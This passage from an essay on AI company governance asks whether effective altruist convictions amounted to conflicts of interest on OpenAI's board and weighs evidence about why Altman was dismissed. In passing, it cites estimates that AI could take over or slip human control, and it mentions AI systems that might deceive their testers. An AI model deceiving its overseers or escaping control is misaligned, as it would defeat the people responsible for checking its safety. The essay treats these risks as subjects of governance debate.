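McCauley's seat at Effective Ventures meets the first rule, because she could resign from it, but her opinion about AI does not. The second rule also makes it hard to treat fear of AI as a conflict, because that fear led some people to campaign against building advanced AI and others to found Anthropic and build it. But Bero and Grundy's third rule gives the critics some help. A funder that supports much of a small field can spread its own outlook through its grants, as Open Philanthropy could in AI safety.

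The first rule is odd, because a bias that nobody can remove seems at least as worrying as one from an interest that a person can sell. Bero and Grundy's critics reject the distinction. In *Dangers of neglecting non-financial conflicts of interest in health and medicine*, Wiersma, Kerridge and Lipworth (2018) see no meaningful conceptual difference between financial and non-financial conflicts and few practical ones. *Conflicts of Interest in Nutrition* summarises an intermediate position held by the legal scholar Marc Rodwin. He divides conflicts into incentives and conflicting loyalties, and the loyalties can include allegiance to a viewpoint.

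Researchers have repeatedly found that industry funding shifts results towards the sponsor's product, even in studies with sound methods. *Understanding "interests"*, a 2025 review, reports that researchers have studied belief much less, but it finds growing evidence that non-financial interests can also cause problems. Because beliefs have received less study, the smaller amount of evidence against them is weak support for the idea that they are harmless.

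Some institutions have settled the question in practice by defining conflicts of interest broadly. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which publishes guidelines on medical treatment, has a code that lists several personal interests that involve no money, according to *Managing Conflicts of Interest in the UK National Institute for Health and Care Excellence*. These include holding office in an advocacy group with a direct interest in the matter and publicly stating a clear opinion that others could reasonably see as prejudicing a fair reading of the evidence. Under a rule like that, McCauley would have had to disclose her trusteeship, and Sutskever, D'Angelo and Altman might all have had to disclose signing the extinction statement.

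Wiersma and colleagues are more convincing than Bero and Grundy about bias, since a firm conviction can distort someone's judgement as badly as a fee can, but less convincing about the remedy. Bero and Grundy describe a model panel for awarding research grants, whose organisers recruit people with contrasting opinions. Each member writes a statement on how their background might affect their decisions, and the panel later publishes a summary. Only members with a relevant financial conflict have to leave the room.

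OpenAI's board had always mixed public-benefit and corporate interests, Platformer observed, but by the time of the dismissal it had arguably tilted away from the corporate side. Under Bero and Grundy's approach, the board would have filled its empty seats with people who held different views, and Toner and McCauley could have stayed.

### What Delaware's judges look for

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, and Delaware judges regularly have to decide whether a director can be impartial. The opinion most useful to the critics is Strine (2003), *In re Oracle Corp. Derivative Litigation*. In January 2001 four directors of the software company Oracle sold shares, and on 1 March the company announced that it had missed its forecasts. The chief executive, Larry Ellison, had sold more than $894 million worth. Stockholders sued on the company's behalf, alleging insider trading.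 Oracle asked two newer directors, both Stanford professors, to decide whether the company should pursue the claims. They interviewed 70 witnesses and, in a 1,110-page report, advised against it.

Leo Strine, the judge, refused to end the case as the two investigators, both Stanford professors, had advised. One of the accused directors was a Stanford colleague who had taught one of them. Another had given the university millions of dollars, and Ellison had discussed a proposed $170 million scholarship programme with Stanford. None of these men could have had the professors fired, and Strine found no sign that anyone controlled them. He still had reasonable doubts about their impartiality, because "Homo sapiens is not merely homo economicus". People also act from love, friendship and collegiality, he wrote, and some try to live by "a guiding creed or set of moral values". He added that directors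 belong to institutions where certain things are "just not done", or where doing them lowers a person's standing.

That fairly describes how a movement could influence someone without paying them. But the professors' difficulty was that they had to judge particular people, two of them benefactors of their university. Toner and McCauley were judging Altman, who was no patron of effective altruism. Strine mentioned creeds to show that money isn't the only human motive, and he did not rule that having a creed disqualifies a director. Oracle's committee also had to prove its own independence, whereas a stockholder who challenges an ordinary board has to give the court reasons to doubt the board's independence.

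Strine had moved to the Delaware Supreme Court by the time it decided *Marchand v. Barnhill* in 2019. Three people had died after eating contaminated ice cream made by Blue Bell Creameries, and a stockholder wanted to sue the company's managers, who included members of the Kruse family. The outcome depended on whether one director, W.J. Rankin, was independent of the family. He had started as an administrative assistant to one of the Kruses, spent 28 years at the company and risen to chief financial officer. The family had also led the fundraising for a college building named after him. A lower court found him independent, partly because he had once voted against the chief executive, Paul Kruse, on a governance question. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It reasoned that suing Kruse was a much more serious step than voting against him, and that Rankin's debt of gratitude to the family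 gave reason to doubt that he could consider a suit impartially.

The ruling can be used both for and against people with careers in effective altruism. A director can owe a former employer a great deal after the job has ended, so Toner's departure from Open Philanthropy years before the vote does not fully answer the charge. A single act of dissent also does not prove that someone is free of a group. But Rankin was indebted to the family he would have had to sue, whereas the vote on Altman was not about Toner's former employer.

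In March 2025, Delaware's legislature added a definition of a disinterested director to section 144 of the Delaware Code. Such a director is not a party to the transaction, has no material interest in it, and has no material relationship with anyone who does. A material interest is a benefit, or the avoidance of a harm, that the company's stockholders don't all share. A material relationship can be "familial, financial, professional, employment, or other", if one would reasonably expect it to impair the director's objectivity. Holding a belief is neither a benefit nor a relationship, though a post at a charity could qualify as a relationship, but only if the charity had a stake in the deal.

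The amendment also made listed companies' directors harder to challenge. If the board has found that a director meets the stock exchange's independence rules, courts presume the director is disinterested, and only "substantial and particularized facts" can overcome the presumption. Delaware's Supreme Court upheld the amendments in February 2026, according to Sidley's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Section 144 Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026).

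In June 2026 a Delaware judge interpreted the new test for the first time, in Ayers v. Foley. The stockholder who sued pointed out that three directors sat on several boards with the interested party and had invested in sports teams alongside him. The judge held that this was not enough. As Duane Morris' *Court of Chancery Provides First Interpretation...* explains, a plaintiff must show that the ties matter, and many trivial ties do not add up to a serious one.

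The presumption would not have protected OpenAI's directors in 2023, because their nonprofit had no shares to list, and it does not cover Anthropic's trustees, who are not directors. The reasoning is still useful for assessing D'Angelo's supposed "deep ties" to effective altruism, which consisted largely of a seat on the board of Moskovitz's company. Shared board service alone did not persuade the judge in Ayers.

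In these cases, Delaware judges look for a tie between the director and someone with a stake in the particular decision. If OpenAI's board had voted on a deal with Anthropic, in which Moskovitz had invested, a judge might well have wanted to know more about Toner's ties to him, because his money also supported her employer. The vote to remove Altman would raise the same doubt only if Moskovitz or the movement stood to gain from it.

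### If belief disqualifies

A company that kept people off its board for having strong convictions about AI would also have to exclude many of effective altruism's critics. Khosla's article has its own creed, that the best companies follow their founders' vision and that the good founders do far outweighs the harm from bad ones. He offered no more proof for it than Bostrom has for superintelligence. His phrase "the wrong religion" also seems to imply that there is a right one. A director who believed that markets sort out most problems, or that faster progress is nearly always better, would bring a doctrine to every vote on safety. Scientific American's *OpenAI's Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* turned the accusation around, calling Altman's return a victory for effective accelerationists and the nonprofit "entirely beholden to the forces of capitalism".

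People rarely apply a rule against prior beliefs to both sides. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has removed outside advisers from its committees for having expressed worries about the safety of a drug or device. *When is a point of view a conflict of interest?* (Lenzer, 2016) found that the agency could not name one adviser it had removed for enthusiasm. Bero and Grundy cite an analysis in which every removal of a worried adviser led to a decision that favoured the industry. The officials may have believed they were neutral each time. But worry looks like bias to people who regard optimism as normal, and a committee that loses only its worried members will approve more drugs.

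Directors can also fail in their duty by worrying too little. Atkins and Lockwood (2019) explain in *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill* that the Blue Bell stockholder also accused the company's directors of making no real effort to oversee food safety, and that the court let the claim proceed. The stockholder did not have to show that the directors held particular beliefs about listeria.

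The critics' best reply is that effective altruism is an organised movement with grants, jobs and conferences, so a person who breaks with it may lose friends and the chance of a next post, while someone who merely thinks well of markets can change their mind and lose nothing. This is a good reply, and Strine's remarks about institutions and standing support it. But it also narrows the charge considerably. The charge then applies to McCauley and Robinson, who held office in the movement, less strongly to Toner, and not to Sutskever, whose only link was a belief.

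Venture capitalists, like effective altruists, form a network that can do people favours. They fund companies, fill board seats and recommend one another's friends for jobs, and they have far more money in AI than Open Philanthropy ever gave to AI safety. A director who hoped to raise money from them would also have something to lose by offending them. Applied evenly, the reply would count McCauley's trusteeship against her, and Khosla's shares against him if he ever wanted a seat on the board, regardless of what either of them thinks about the end of the world.

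## The case for overseers who share the concern about risk

Khosla complained that OpenAI's directors believed too strongly in the danger of AI. The opposing argument is that this belief was a good reason to have them on the board:

1. The body exists to guard against grave harm.
2. Guarding against it will sometimes mean giving up revenue, for example by delaying a product or turning down an investor.
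3. People who doubt that the harm is real will seldom pay that price.
4. Therefore, risk concern is a qualification for the job.

In 2024, Gary Marcus, a psychologist and frequent critic of AI companies, came close to making this whole argument. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board when Altman returned, had disputed Toner's account of events in The Economist. Marcus took her side in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*. Altman had told the US Senate that he most feared the damage his industry might do, and Marcus wrote that the board existed to prevent that damage.

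Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit, which accused OpenAI's leaders of abandoning its charitable mission. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), she had worried in 2023 that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced. Skeet (2023), in *OpenAI's board might have been dysfunctional–but they made the right choice*, took the old board's defeat as proof that ethics stands little chance against profit. If Skeet is right, a director with weak convictions will give way to commercial pressure.

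OpenAI used to accept much of this. According to *OpenAI was never going to save us from the robot apocalypse* (2023), its founders thought AGI might end the world and wanted to keep commercial incentives from guiding its development, though the paper argues that their plan for controlling the pace of progress never made sense. In June 2023 Altman said it was important that the board could fire him. *The OpenAI Affair and the Nature of Business* (2023) quotes the journalist Ezra Klein, who remembered everyone at OpenAI telling him how much the nonprofit board mattered.

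When Toner joined OpenAI's board in September 2021, Brockman welcomed her and praised her thinking about AI's long-term risks (OpenAI, 2021). Altman called her emphasis on safety "critical for our efforts and mission", though critics later attacked her for it.

### The 2017 grant

Open Philanthropy had acted on the argument four years earlier, in 2017, when it promised OpenAI $30 million over three years and received a board seat, which went to Holden Karnofsky, who ran the funder. The blogger Benjamin Hoffman (2017) quotes Open Philanthropy's published reasoning in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, especially the chance to help shape OpenAI's approach to safety and governance. It thought the money would probably do some good too, but did not base its case for the grant on that.

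At $10 million a year, the grant would have paid for about a third of OpenAI's 2017 spending, which was a little over $30 million. The full grant was only about 3% of the up to $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had pledged, but pledged money might not all be paid.

Karnofsky was close to some of the people he would oversee. He had shared a house with Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela (Mathews and Goldman, 2025, *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband*). Paul Christiano, another OpenAI researcher, also lived there. Open Philanthropy disclosed these relationships when it published the grant, which let readers discount Karnofsky's enthusiasm but did not make him impartial about his housemates.

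The best account of what Karnofsky did with the board seat is in a forum discussion, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*. A commenter who had reread the correspondence and talked to him wrote that he made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them. The commenter added that it is hard to show what any director changed. This is little evidence for four years on the board, though a director's most useful work may be getting the company to drop a bad plan before the public hears of it.

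Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021. The three-year grant had ended, and the Amodeis had left OpenAI to found Anthropic. Daniela Amodei, by then Karnofsky's wife, was Anthropic's president, so he could hardly have kept overseeing its competitor. Toner, who had worked under him at Open Philanthropy, succeeded him, and McCauley had been a director since November 2018. In January 2025 Karnofsky joined Anthropic to work on its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of powerful models.

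### Second thoughts within the movement

Some people in and around the movement disliked the deal from the start. Hoffman argued that because the sum was small for OpenAI, Open Philanthropy must have given up something more valuable than money for the seat. If OpenAI didn't need the money, it must have wanted something else, most obviously the approval of a leading funder of AI safety. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. A commenter objected that OpenAI already had famous founders and all the talent it wanted, so it didn't need anyone's approval. Hoffman replied that he was thinking of people who would arrive a year later, see who had funded OpenAI, and take the grant as an endorsement.

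In the 2023 forum debate *What did AI safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs*, a defender of the grant called it probably the best Open Philanthropy had made, because of the influence it bought. But the defender acknowledged that it might have encouraged effective altruists to work at OpenAI, and considered this its main drawback. The defender guessed that people with such motives had brought advanced AI forward by between six months and three years, though most of them would have worked there without the grant.

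Others in the debate cared more about the race between AI companies. One asked whether the grant would have been worthwhile if it had sped up the race by even a thousandth of a percent. The defender would gladly accept that to make OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment. The critic thought a speed-up of a tenth of a percent would probably outweigh that gain, but admitted that a decent counterargument could change their mind. None of them could measure either effect.

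The charge that the money itself did harm is weaker. The commenter who had reread the correspondence thought OpenAI would almost certainly have started without it, but would probably have run short of cash sooner and set up its for-profit company before 2019. If so, Open Philanthropy slightly delayed the commercial turn that many of its critics regret.

Another commenter replied by comparing research to drawing balls from an urn at $1 million a draw, where each draw has a 1% chance of producing an impressive model. Thirty draws give a 26% chance of at least one success. But a laboratory that can already afford 300 draws has a 95% chance without the grant, and thirty more draws add only about one percentage point. How much the grant mattered therefore depends on how much of the pledged billion OpenAI could have collected.

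The charge that Open Philanthropy gained no control is stronger. Karnofsky had one vote on a board that had nine members by 2021. The directors chose their own successors, so the movement's influence depended on whether the other directors continued to welcome it. OpenAI had the money and the association with a safety funder whether or not anyone took Karnofsky's advice.

In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to alignment over four years, and one participant in the forum debate thought the grant had been worthwhile. Another pointed out that the computing power used in training was growing about 4.2-fold a year. At that rate, 20% of OpenAI's 2023 capacity would be less than 0.1% of its 2027 capacity. OpenAI later disbanded the team that was supposed to use the promised computing power.

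The effective altruism movement came closest to controlling OpenAI by accident, when the board shrank, but the directors could not keep Altman out after dismissing him. In the forum discussion *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI*, one member blamed inexperience, and another had long expected narrow, opaque efforts to backfire like this. A commenter on *OpenAI announces new members to board of directors* thought that people who expected AGI soon would regret helping OpenAI at all, while others would regret letting AI safety damage a movement that also did other things.

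Karnofsky defended the grant before the dismissal, in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*. He agreed that faster progress leaves less time to prepare, but he thought OpenAI had set some good precedents and probably cared more about the risks than whatever company would have existed in its place. He was judging his own grant, which is a reason for caution, but by then his wife was running a rival company, so he had no family interest in flattering OpenAI.

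### Concern, expertise and membership

Two directors who are equally afraid of AI could still vote in opposite ways on the same product, because they may disagree about how much revenue to give up for safety. According to Morley and colleagues, Anthropic's founders believe that safety and commercial success go together, and that the company can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales. Karnofsky takes a more troubled view. In *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), he says that a careful company needs some success to have any influence, but that by releasing powerful systems it also gives everyone less time to understand them.

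Overseers who doubt the risk might still accept sacrifices for safety. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified at the Musk trial as a paid expert for Musk. Musk's lawyer asked him to assume that Altman had released a model without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer said that a board could not accept this even if the model turned out to be safe, because safety was a core part of OpenAI's mission. When OpenAI's lawyer pressed him on his ignorance of AI, he said he did not need to understand the technology to know a nonprofit board's responsibilities.

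A conscientious director who thought the talk of extinction was silly could enforce that standard. But the standard helps only when someone has broken an existing rule. A director must also decide whether the rules are strict enough, how much delay a doubtful test result justifies, and when to ask for something nobody else has proposed. In making those decisions, a director who puts the danger at one in a million will rationally give up very little to reduce it.

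Christiano is an example of what a worried director may ask for. He joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make the risk acceptable. By November he thought the chance of an AI takeover within a year was closer to 10% than to 1%, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). He wanted developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect those algorithms from theft, which he thought might take six to twelve months. He was speaking for himself and admitted that few people agreed.

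A director who dismissed the risk would probably not propose such an expensive pause. Still, part of Christiano's argument should appeal even to people who dismiss the risk. He fears that an adversary could steal the algorithms and race ahead while American companies slowed down. Khosla, who worries more about China than about sentient machines, could support better security for that reason alone.

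Concern about risk is not enough to make a good overseer. Altman has it, and it does not qualify him to oversee himself. A person can also fear AI without being able to tell a sound safety evaluation from a poor one, or have that skill without the fear. When it appointed the computer scientist Zico Kolter in August 2024, OpenAI (2024) said it was adding "expertise in AI safety and alignment", which describes his knowledge rather than his fears. Morley and colleagues call Anthropic's trustees "experts in AI and ethics". That description fits Christiano much better than Shah or Bahl.

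Even people who study the danger full-time can be badly wrong about it. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was warning about AI before effective altruism had a name, accuses Open Philanthropy and the wider movement of such an error. He recalls that as late as 2020 the funder's thinking centred on an estimate that AGI was about thirty years away. Six years later, Christiano gave superintelligence "maybe a 1/3 chance" of arriving within a year unless the industry slowed down. Yudkowsky has his own theory to defend, but his complaint that so much of the funding depended on one set of estimates is serious. A board recruited entirely from the same circle is likely to share the same mistakes.

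Nobody has to join the effective altruism movement to worry about AI risk or to be an expert. Hinton and Bengio are experts who worry about it, and neither needed a post at an effective altruist charity. A company might still learn something useful from a candidate's membership, for instance that the candidate has thought about AI risk for ten years and turned down better-paid work, but an interviewer could learn that by asking.

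A board of people with the same fear can also neglect other harms. Marcus cites the late philosopher Daniel Dennett, who called it "an immoral act of vandalism" for companies to create fake people with AI. Someone focused on extinction may consider that minor, although it already affects people who use chatbots. Campbell's team at OpenAI worried that a few companies would control too much of the world's AI. Karnofsky shares a version of that worry. He strongly disagrees that all will be well if AI does what its owners want, because the owner might be a tyrant.

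Directors who share the concern about AI risk may misjudge people too. OpenAI's board could not have learned from the literature on AI risk that nearly all of the company's employees would threaten to leave within three days. Business experience did not guarantee better judgment either, since D'Angelo ran a company and voted for the dismissal. As far as outsiders can tell, the board lacked someone who knew the staff well and was prepared to argue that the plan would fail. Directors also depend on what managers tell them. McCauley testified that OpenAI's structure could resist investors only if its leaders kept the board informed, and a director's fear of AI does not ensure that they will.

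### Two candidates

Suppose an AI company has one empty board seat and two candidates, both of whom think there is a 10% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe within ten years. One runs a research programme at an effective altruist organisation. The other has spent twenty years inspecting nuclear power stations.

Anyone who would reject the researcher for believing in doom has to reject the inspector as well. Someone who finds the inspector acceptable but not the researcher must be objecting to something other than that belief.

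The researcher could have a conflict of interest, since their salary may come from Coefficient Giving, whose main donor has invested in Anthropic. The inspector could have one too, since a former employer may now sell electricity to data centres, or the inspector may hope for consulting work from the industry.

The 10% figure doesn't reflect the differences in their skills. The inspector has read hundreds of incident reports and knows how operators explain away a near miss. More important, the inspector may have ordered a shutdown while managers complained about the cost, a rare experience close to what the board may need. But nuclear engineers can draw on decades of data about how pumps and valves fail, and nobody has such data for an AI system that might deceive its testers. The researcher may know much more about that problem, or may have spent those years organising conferences, so their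 job titles alone can't show which of them would be the better overseer.

The company should also consider who is already on the board. If three directors learned about AI risk from the same books and colleagues as the researcher, adding the researcher as a fourth who also estimates the risk at 10% provides little further evidence that the estimate is right. An inspector who reached 10% in a different way provides more, and is more likely to notice when the others have skipped a step in their reasoning. For the same reason, the researcher would be the more useful choice for a board full of nuclear inspectors.

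That leaves the candidates' credibility with employees and investors, many of whom, after 2023, would probably accept a hard decision more readily from the inspector. A board cannot ignore this, because it needs the staff to carry out its decisions. But a company that always prefers the candidate without the effective altruist label will sometimes reject the better overseer because of other people's prejudice, so credibility should decide only between candidates who are otherwise about equal. OpenAI had three empty seats in the autumn of 2023 and could have appointed both candidates.

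## Whether movement beliefs led to Altman's dismissal

The vote to dismiss Altman is the best test of whether effective altruism had captured OpenAI's board. If it had, the directors acted on the movement's beliefs about AI safety, presumably to slow the company down or stop a release. Their private papers from before the vote should then be about the dangers of AI, and Toner and McCauley, the two directors with clear ties to the movement, should have led the others. The rival explanation is that the directors no longer believed what Altman told them. If so, their papers should be about his conduct, and people outside the movement should have made the same complaints.

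Both explanations could be partly true, since a chief executive can mislead a board about safety. Even if the ties did not cause the decision, they may have affected how the directors carried it out, or made it easier for opponents to discredit them afterwards.

### Sutskever's memo

Before the vote, Sutskever sent D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley a 52-page memo about Altman. The memo is unusually good evidence because he wrote it before the public argument about effective altruism began. Musk's lawyer questioned him about it under oath on 1 October 2025, and a LessWrong user posted the exchange as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*. Sutskever confirmed that on the first page he had accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He thought the board should dismiss Altman. He also wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

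The complaints Sutskever discussed in his deposition were mostly about how Altman treated senior colleagues, although two of his three readers had ties to effective altruism and an appeal to its doctrine might have worked on them. One complaint dated from when Dario Amodei still worked at OpenAI and wanted to run all its research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever blamed Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting these demands, and testified that Altman should have rejected them outright. That complaint would be strange coming from someone acting on behalf of a movement with close ties to people at Anthropic.

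The timing also suggests that Sutskever instigated the dismissal. He had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but it wasn't feasible until several directors left and the majority was no longer "obviously friendly" with Altman. He had seldom dealt with Toner or McCauley during 2023. *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports Toner's testimony that the process began when Sutskever contacted her with his worries. The request for written evidence most likely came from D'Angelo, who asked whether Sutskever had screenshots.

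Sutskever may also have been concerned about safety. Fortune (2024) reported that he had warned that Altman was paying too little attention to AI's risks, which would be natural for the co-leader of a team working on how to control very capable AI. This is the best evidence that fear of AI contributed to the dismissal, but Sutskever's only known link to effective altruism is a shared belief in those risks.

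The memo is much weaker evidence that Altman lied. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. Sutskever also wrote that Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to run, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, Brad Lightcap, and he never asked Lightcap about it. He told the lawyers that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". But directors can lose trust in someone because of poor evidence, and the memo shows what Sutskever told them before they voted.

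### Explanations from the first weekend

On 17 November, after what it called a "deliberative review", the board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this made it harder for the directors to do their job (Fortune, *Sam Altman out as OpenAI CEO*, 2023). This reason fits the memo but proves little on its own, because a board that wanted to hide a safety motive could have chosen the same words.

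On Sunday morning, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, emailed Satya Nadella, the chief executive, and several others to try to explain the real reason for Altman's dismissal. He began with Sutskever, who had been "increasingly at odds with his boss, Sam, over a variety of issues". Internal Tech Emails (2026) published the email in *The fate of civilization is at stake* after it surfaced in the Musk case. Scott was writing privately and had no reason to protect the board, which had surprised Microsoft. But he was not in the boardroom, and he called his account only Microsoft's best understanding.

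When Emmett Shear became interim chief executive, he wrote on X that he had asked about the board's reasoning before taking the job, and that the directors had not removed Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety". Shear was worried about AI himself, so he had no obvious reason to hide a safety motive. But he also needed to calm employees and customers, and in the same post he assured them that the board supported selling OpenAI's models. The word "specific" also leaves room for a general disagreement about how careful the company should be.

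### The WilmerHale review

In December 2023 a special committee of the new board, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including members of the old board. OpenAI published a summary of their findings in March 2024. WilmerHale concluded that trust between the old board and Altman had broken down, and that the announcement of 17 November had given the directors' reasons accurately. It found that the directors had not acted out of concern about the safety or security of OpenAI's products, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors and customers.

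WilmerHale's finding on pace matters most here. Brian Armstrong had speculated about a "decel" coup, which would require directors who wanted to slow the company down. WilmerHale found no such motive, and it had seen far more of the evidence than Armstrong or Khosla had when they blamed effective altruism.

However, the committee was not a neutral client. Taylor and Summers had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back, and a company that sells AI to businesses benefits when investigators find no fault with its products. OpenAI released only the summary (OODA Loop, *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors*, 2024). Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director who has children with Musk, later testified that the law firm had not told the public what really happened, which bothered her more than anything else about the affair, according to The Verge's live coverage of the trial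 (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026).

Taylor told reporters that WilmerHale's lawyers had found the old board acted in good faith, even though accusing it of fanaticism, as several prominent investors already had, would have been an obvious way for the new board to justify Altman's return. WilmerHale criticised the old board's methods and found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", although the directors had the discretion to remove him. D'Angelo, who had voted for the dismissal, was still on the board when it unanimously backed Altman in March.

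### The exchange in The Economist

Toner gave a fuller public account in May 2024. She said Altman had spent years withholding information from the board and misrepresenting what was happening at the company, "in some cases outright lying". In one of her examples, which Marcus quotes at length, the directors learned about the November 2022 launch of ChatGPT on Twitter. She also said Altman had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes.

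That month she and McCauley wrote an essay for The Economist arguing that governments must regulate AI companies, because a company's own governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure to make a profit. They again gave Altman's conduct as the reason for his dismissal, and said that senior managers had complained to them about a culture of lying. Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine a few days later. They cited WilmerHale's finding that no safety concern had made it necessary to replace Altman, and said they had found him forthcoming in six months of almost daily contact.

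Marcus rightly complained that the reply rebutted a claim she had never made. She had said the directors could not trust Altman, and Taylor and Summers did not address whether he had been candid with the old board. Six months of good behaviour towards a new board is only weak evidence about Altman's character, since a chief executive who has just survived a dismissal has a strong incentive to be open with the next directors.

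Neither Toner and McCauley nor Taylor and Summers said the dismissal was over a safety dispute, though the two pairs of directors disagreed about nearly everything else. Citing a specific danger would have made Toner and McCauley look more responsible in their essay calling for regulation, and Taylor and Summers might have used a safety dispute to portray the old board as alarmist.

### Testimony in Musk v. Altman

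Most of the participants testified under oath in the trial of Musk's lawsuit in the spring of 2026. In video testimony, Toner said that the directors had used the phrase "a pattern of behavior" and had "no one single cause" in mind. She said the pattern concerned Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. The Mendocino Voice reported that McCauley spoke of "buckets of concerns", including lying and complaints from senior leaders, and said that other employees had begun to copy Altman's dishonesty.

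Toner and McCauley had their reputations to defend, and they look better if the board dismissed Altman over concerns about his honesty than if it did so over effective altruist beliefs. People who made the same complaints but had no tie to effective altruism are more useful witnesses.

Murati is the most important of them. She testified that her worry was about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). She now runs a competing company, Thinking Machines Lab, so she may gain if OpenAI looks bad, but she supplied her screenshots before that company existed. She also wanted Altman reinstated in November 2023 and thought the board's process could not be trusted. Because she shared the directors' complaint but opposed what they did about it, it is hard to suspect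 her of inventing the complaint to excuse them.

Zilis testified that the "entire board had voiced extreme concern" about the launch of ChatGPT without warning. She also questioned a possible deal between OpenAI and Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman and Brockman had invested. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reports that Musk's lawyers pressed Altman about Helion and other companies in which he had a stake. Such dealings could trouble a director who had no opinion about superintelligence. Zilis's closeness to Musk is a reason to treat her account with caution, though she sent Altman a supportive message after his dismissal.

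Sutskever's interests were mixed. He had left OpenAI in 2024 to start his own AI company, but he still held a stake in OpenAI that had grown in value, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. He nevertheless confirmed the harshest line of his memo.

These witnesses corroborate one another less than one would expect from their number, because much of what Sutskever knew came from Murati, and the other directors got much of their evidence from Sutskever. If Murati misread Altman, several people may have repeated her mistake. Some independent support comes from Zilis, who had left the board by then, and from Toner's own experience with ChatGPT.

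Altman disputed claims that he was dishonest. Asked in cross-examination whether he was completely trustworthy, he answered "I believe so", according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). The jury rejected Musk's $150 billion lawsuit, as Tabios (2026) reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. The lawsuit was about whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its charitable mission, so the verdict did not settle why the board had dismissed Altman.

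### Honesty about safety

Some of the alleged lies were about safety, and on these the critics have a better argument. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) recounts Murati's testimony that Altman told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviewed models before release. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she said "no". Sutskever's memo had a section, with the word "lying" in its heading, on what Altman told Murati about the same kind of review for GPT-4 Turbo. In his deposition, Sutskever admitted that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* also lists the deployment of GPT-4 in India among the warning signs that led to the dismissal.

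A director who thinks a later model could kill people will be alarmed by a false statement about a safety review, while one who expects AI to remain a useful office tool might treat it as sloppy management. McCauley testified that doubts about the board's oversight were growing at a time when "the stakes" for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". Her fear of AI probably made her less willing to tolerate an unreliable chief executive.

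This does not show that an outside doctrine had replaced her own judgement. Schizer, Musk's expert on nonprofits, objected to the same conduct without claiming to understand AI. OpenAI's directors also had little means of checking a model's safety themselves. Toner described building models as "more like alchemy than chemistry", with no clear-cut way to test whether one was safe, and said that the review board's methods had only gradually become less "slapdash". With such crude tests, a board depends heavily on honest reports from managers, so losing trust in those managers is itself a safety problem.

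This also explains how WilmerHale could say that the decision was not caused by product safety concerns even though Toner kept bringing up safety. She complained that the board could not tell whether the safety processes worked, without saying that a particular product was dangerous.

### The paper, the remark and the merger talks

Three episodes fit the critics' account better. In October 2023 Toner and two co-authors published a paper about how governments and companies can make their promises believable. It contrasted Anthropic, which had held back its chatbot Claude, with OpenAI, whose release of ChatGPT had set off a rush among competitors. Sutskever remembered the paper as praising Anthropic and considered it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director. He discussed Toner's departure from the board with Altman and supported it at least at one point.

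The paper shows that Toner admired a company for giving up revenue to be careful, as many effective altruists would. It does little to explain the vote, because Sutskever disliked the paper but voted with Toner weeks later.

Toner did have a personal reason to want Altman gone. She says that after the paper appeared, he lied to other directors to push her off the board. If so, she had new grounds to distrust him, but she was also judging a man who was trying to remove her. She would have had this conflict of interest even if she had never heard of effective altruism. Critics who concentrated on her philosophy overlooked this more conventional reason to question her impartiality.

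Toner's remark that OpenAI's destruction could be consistent with its mission came after the dismissal. Sutskever recalled a meeting at which executives warned that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that this would be inconsistent with the mission. Toner replied that it would be consistent, and Sutskever thought she put it even more directly. He could imagine agreeing in extreme circumstances, but his answer that weekend was "definitely" no.

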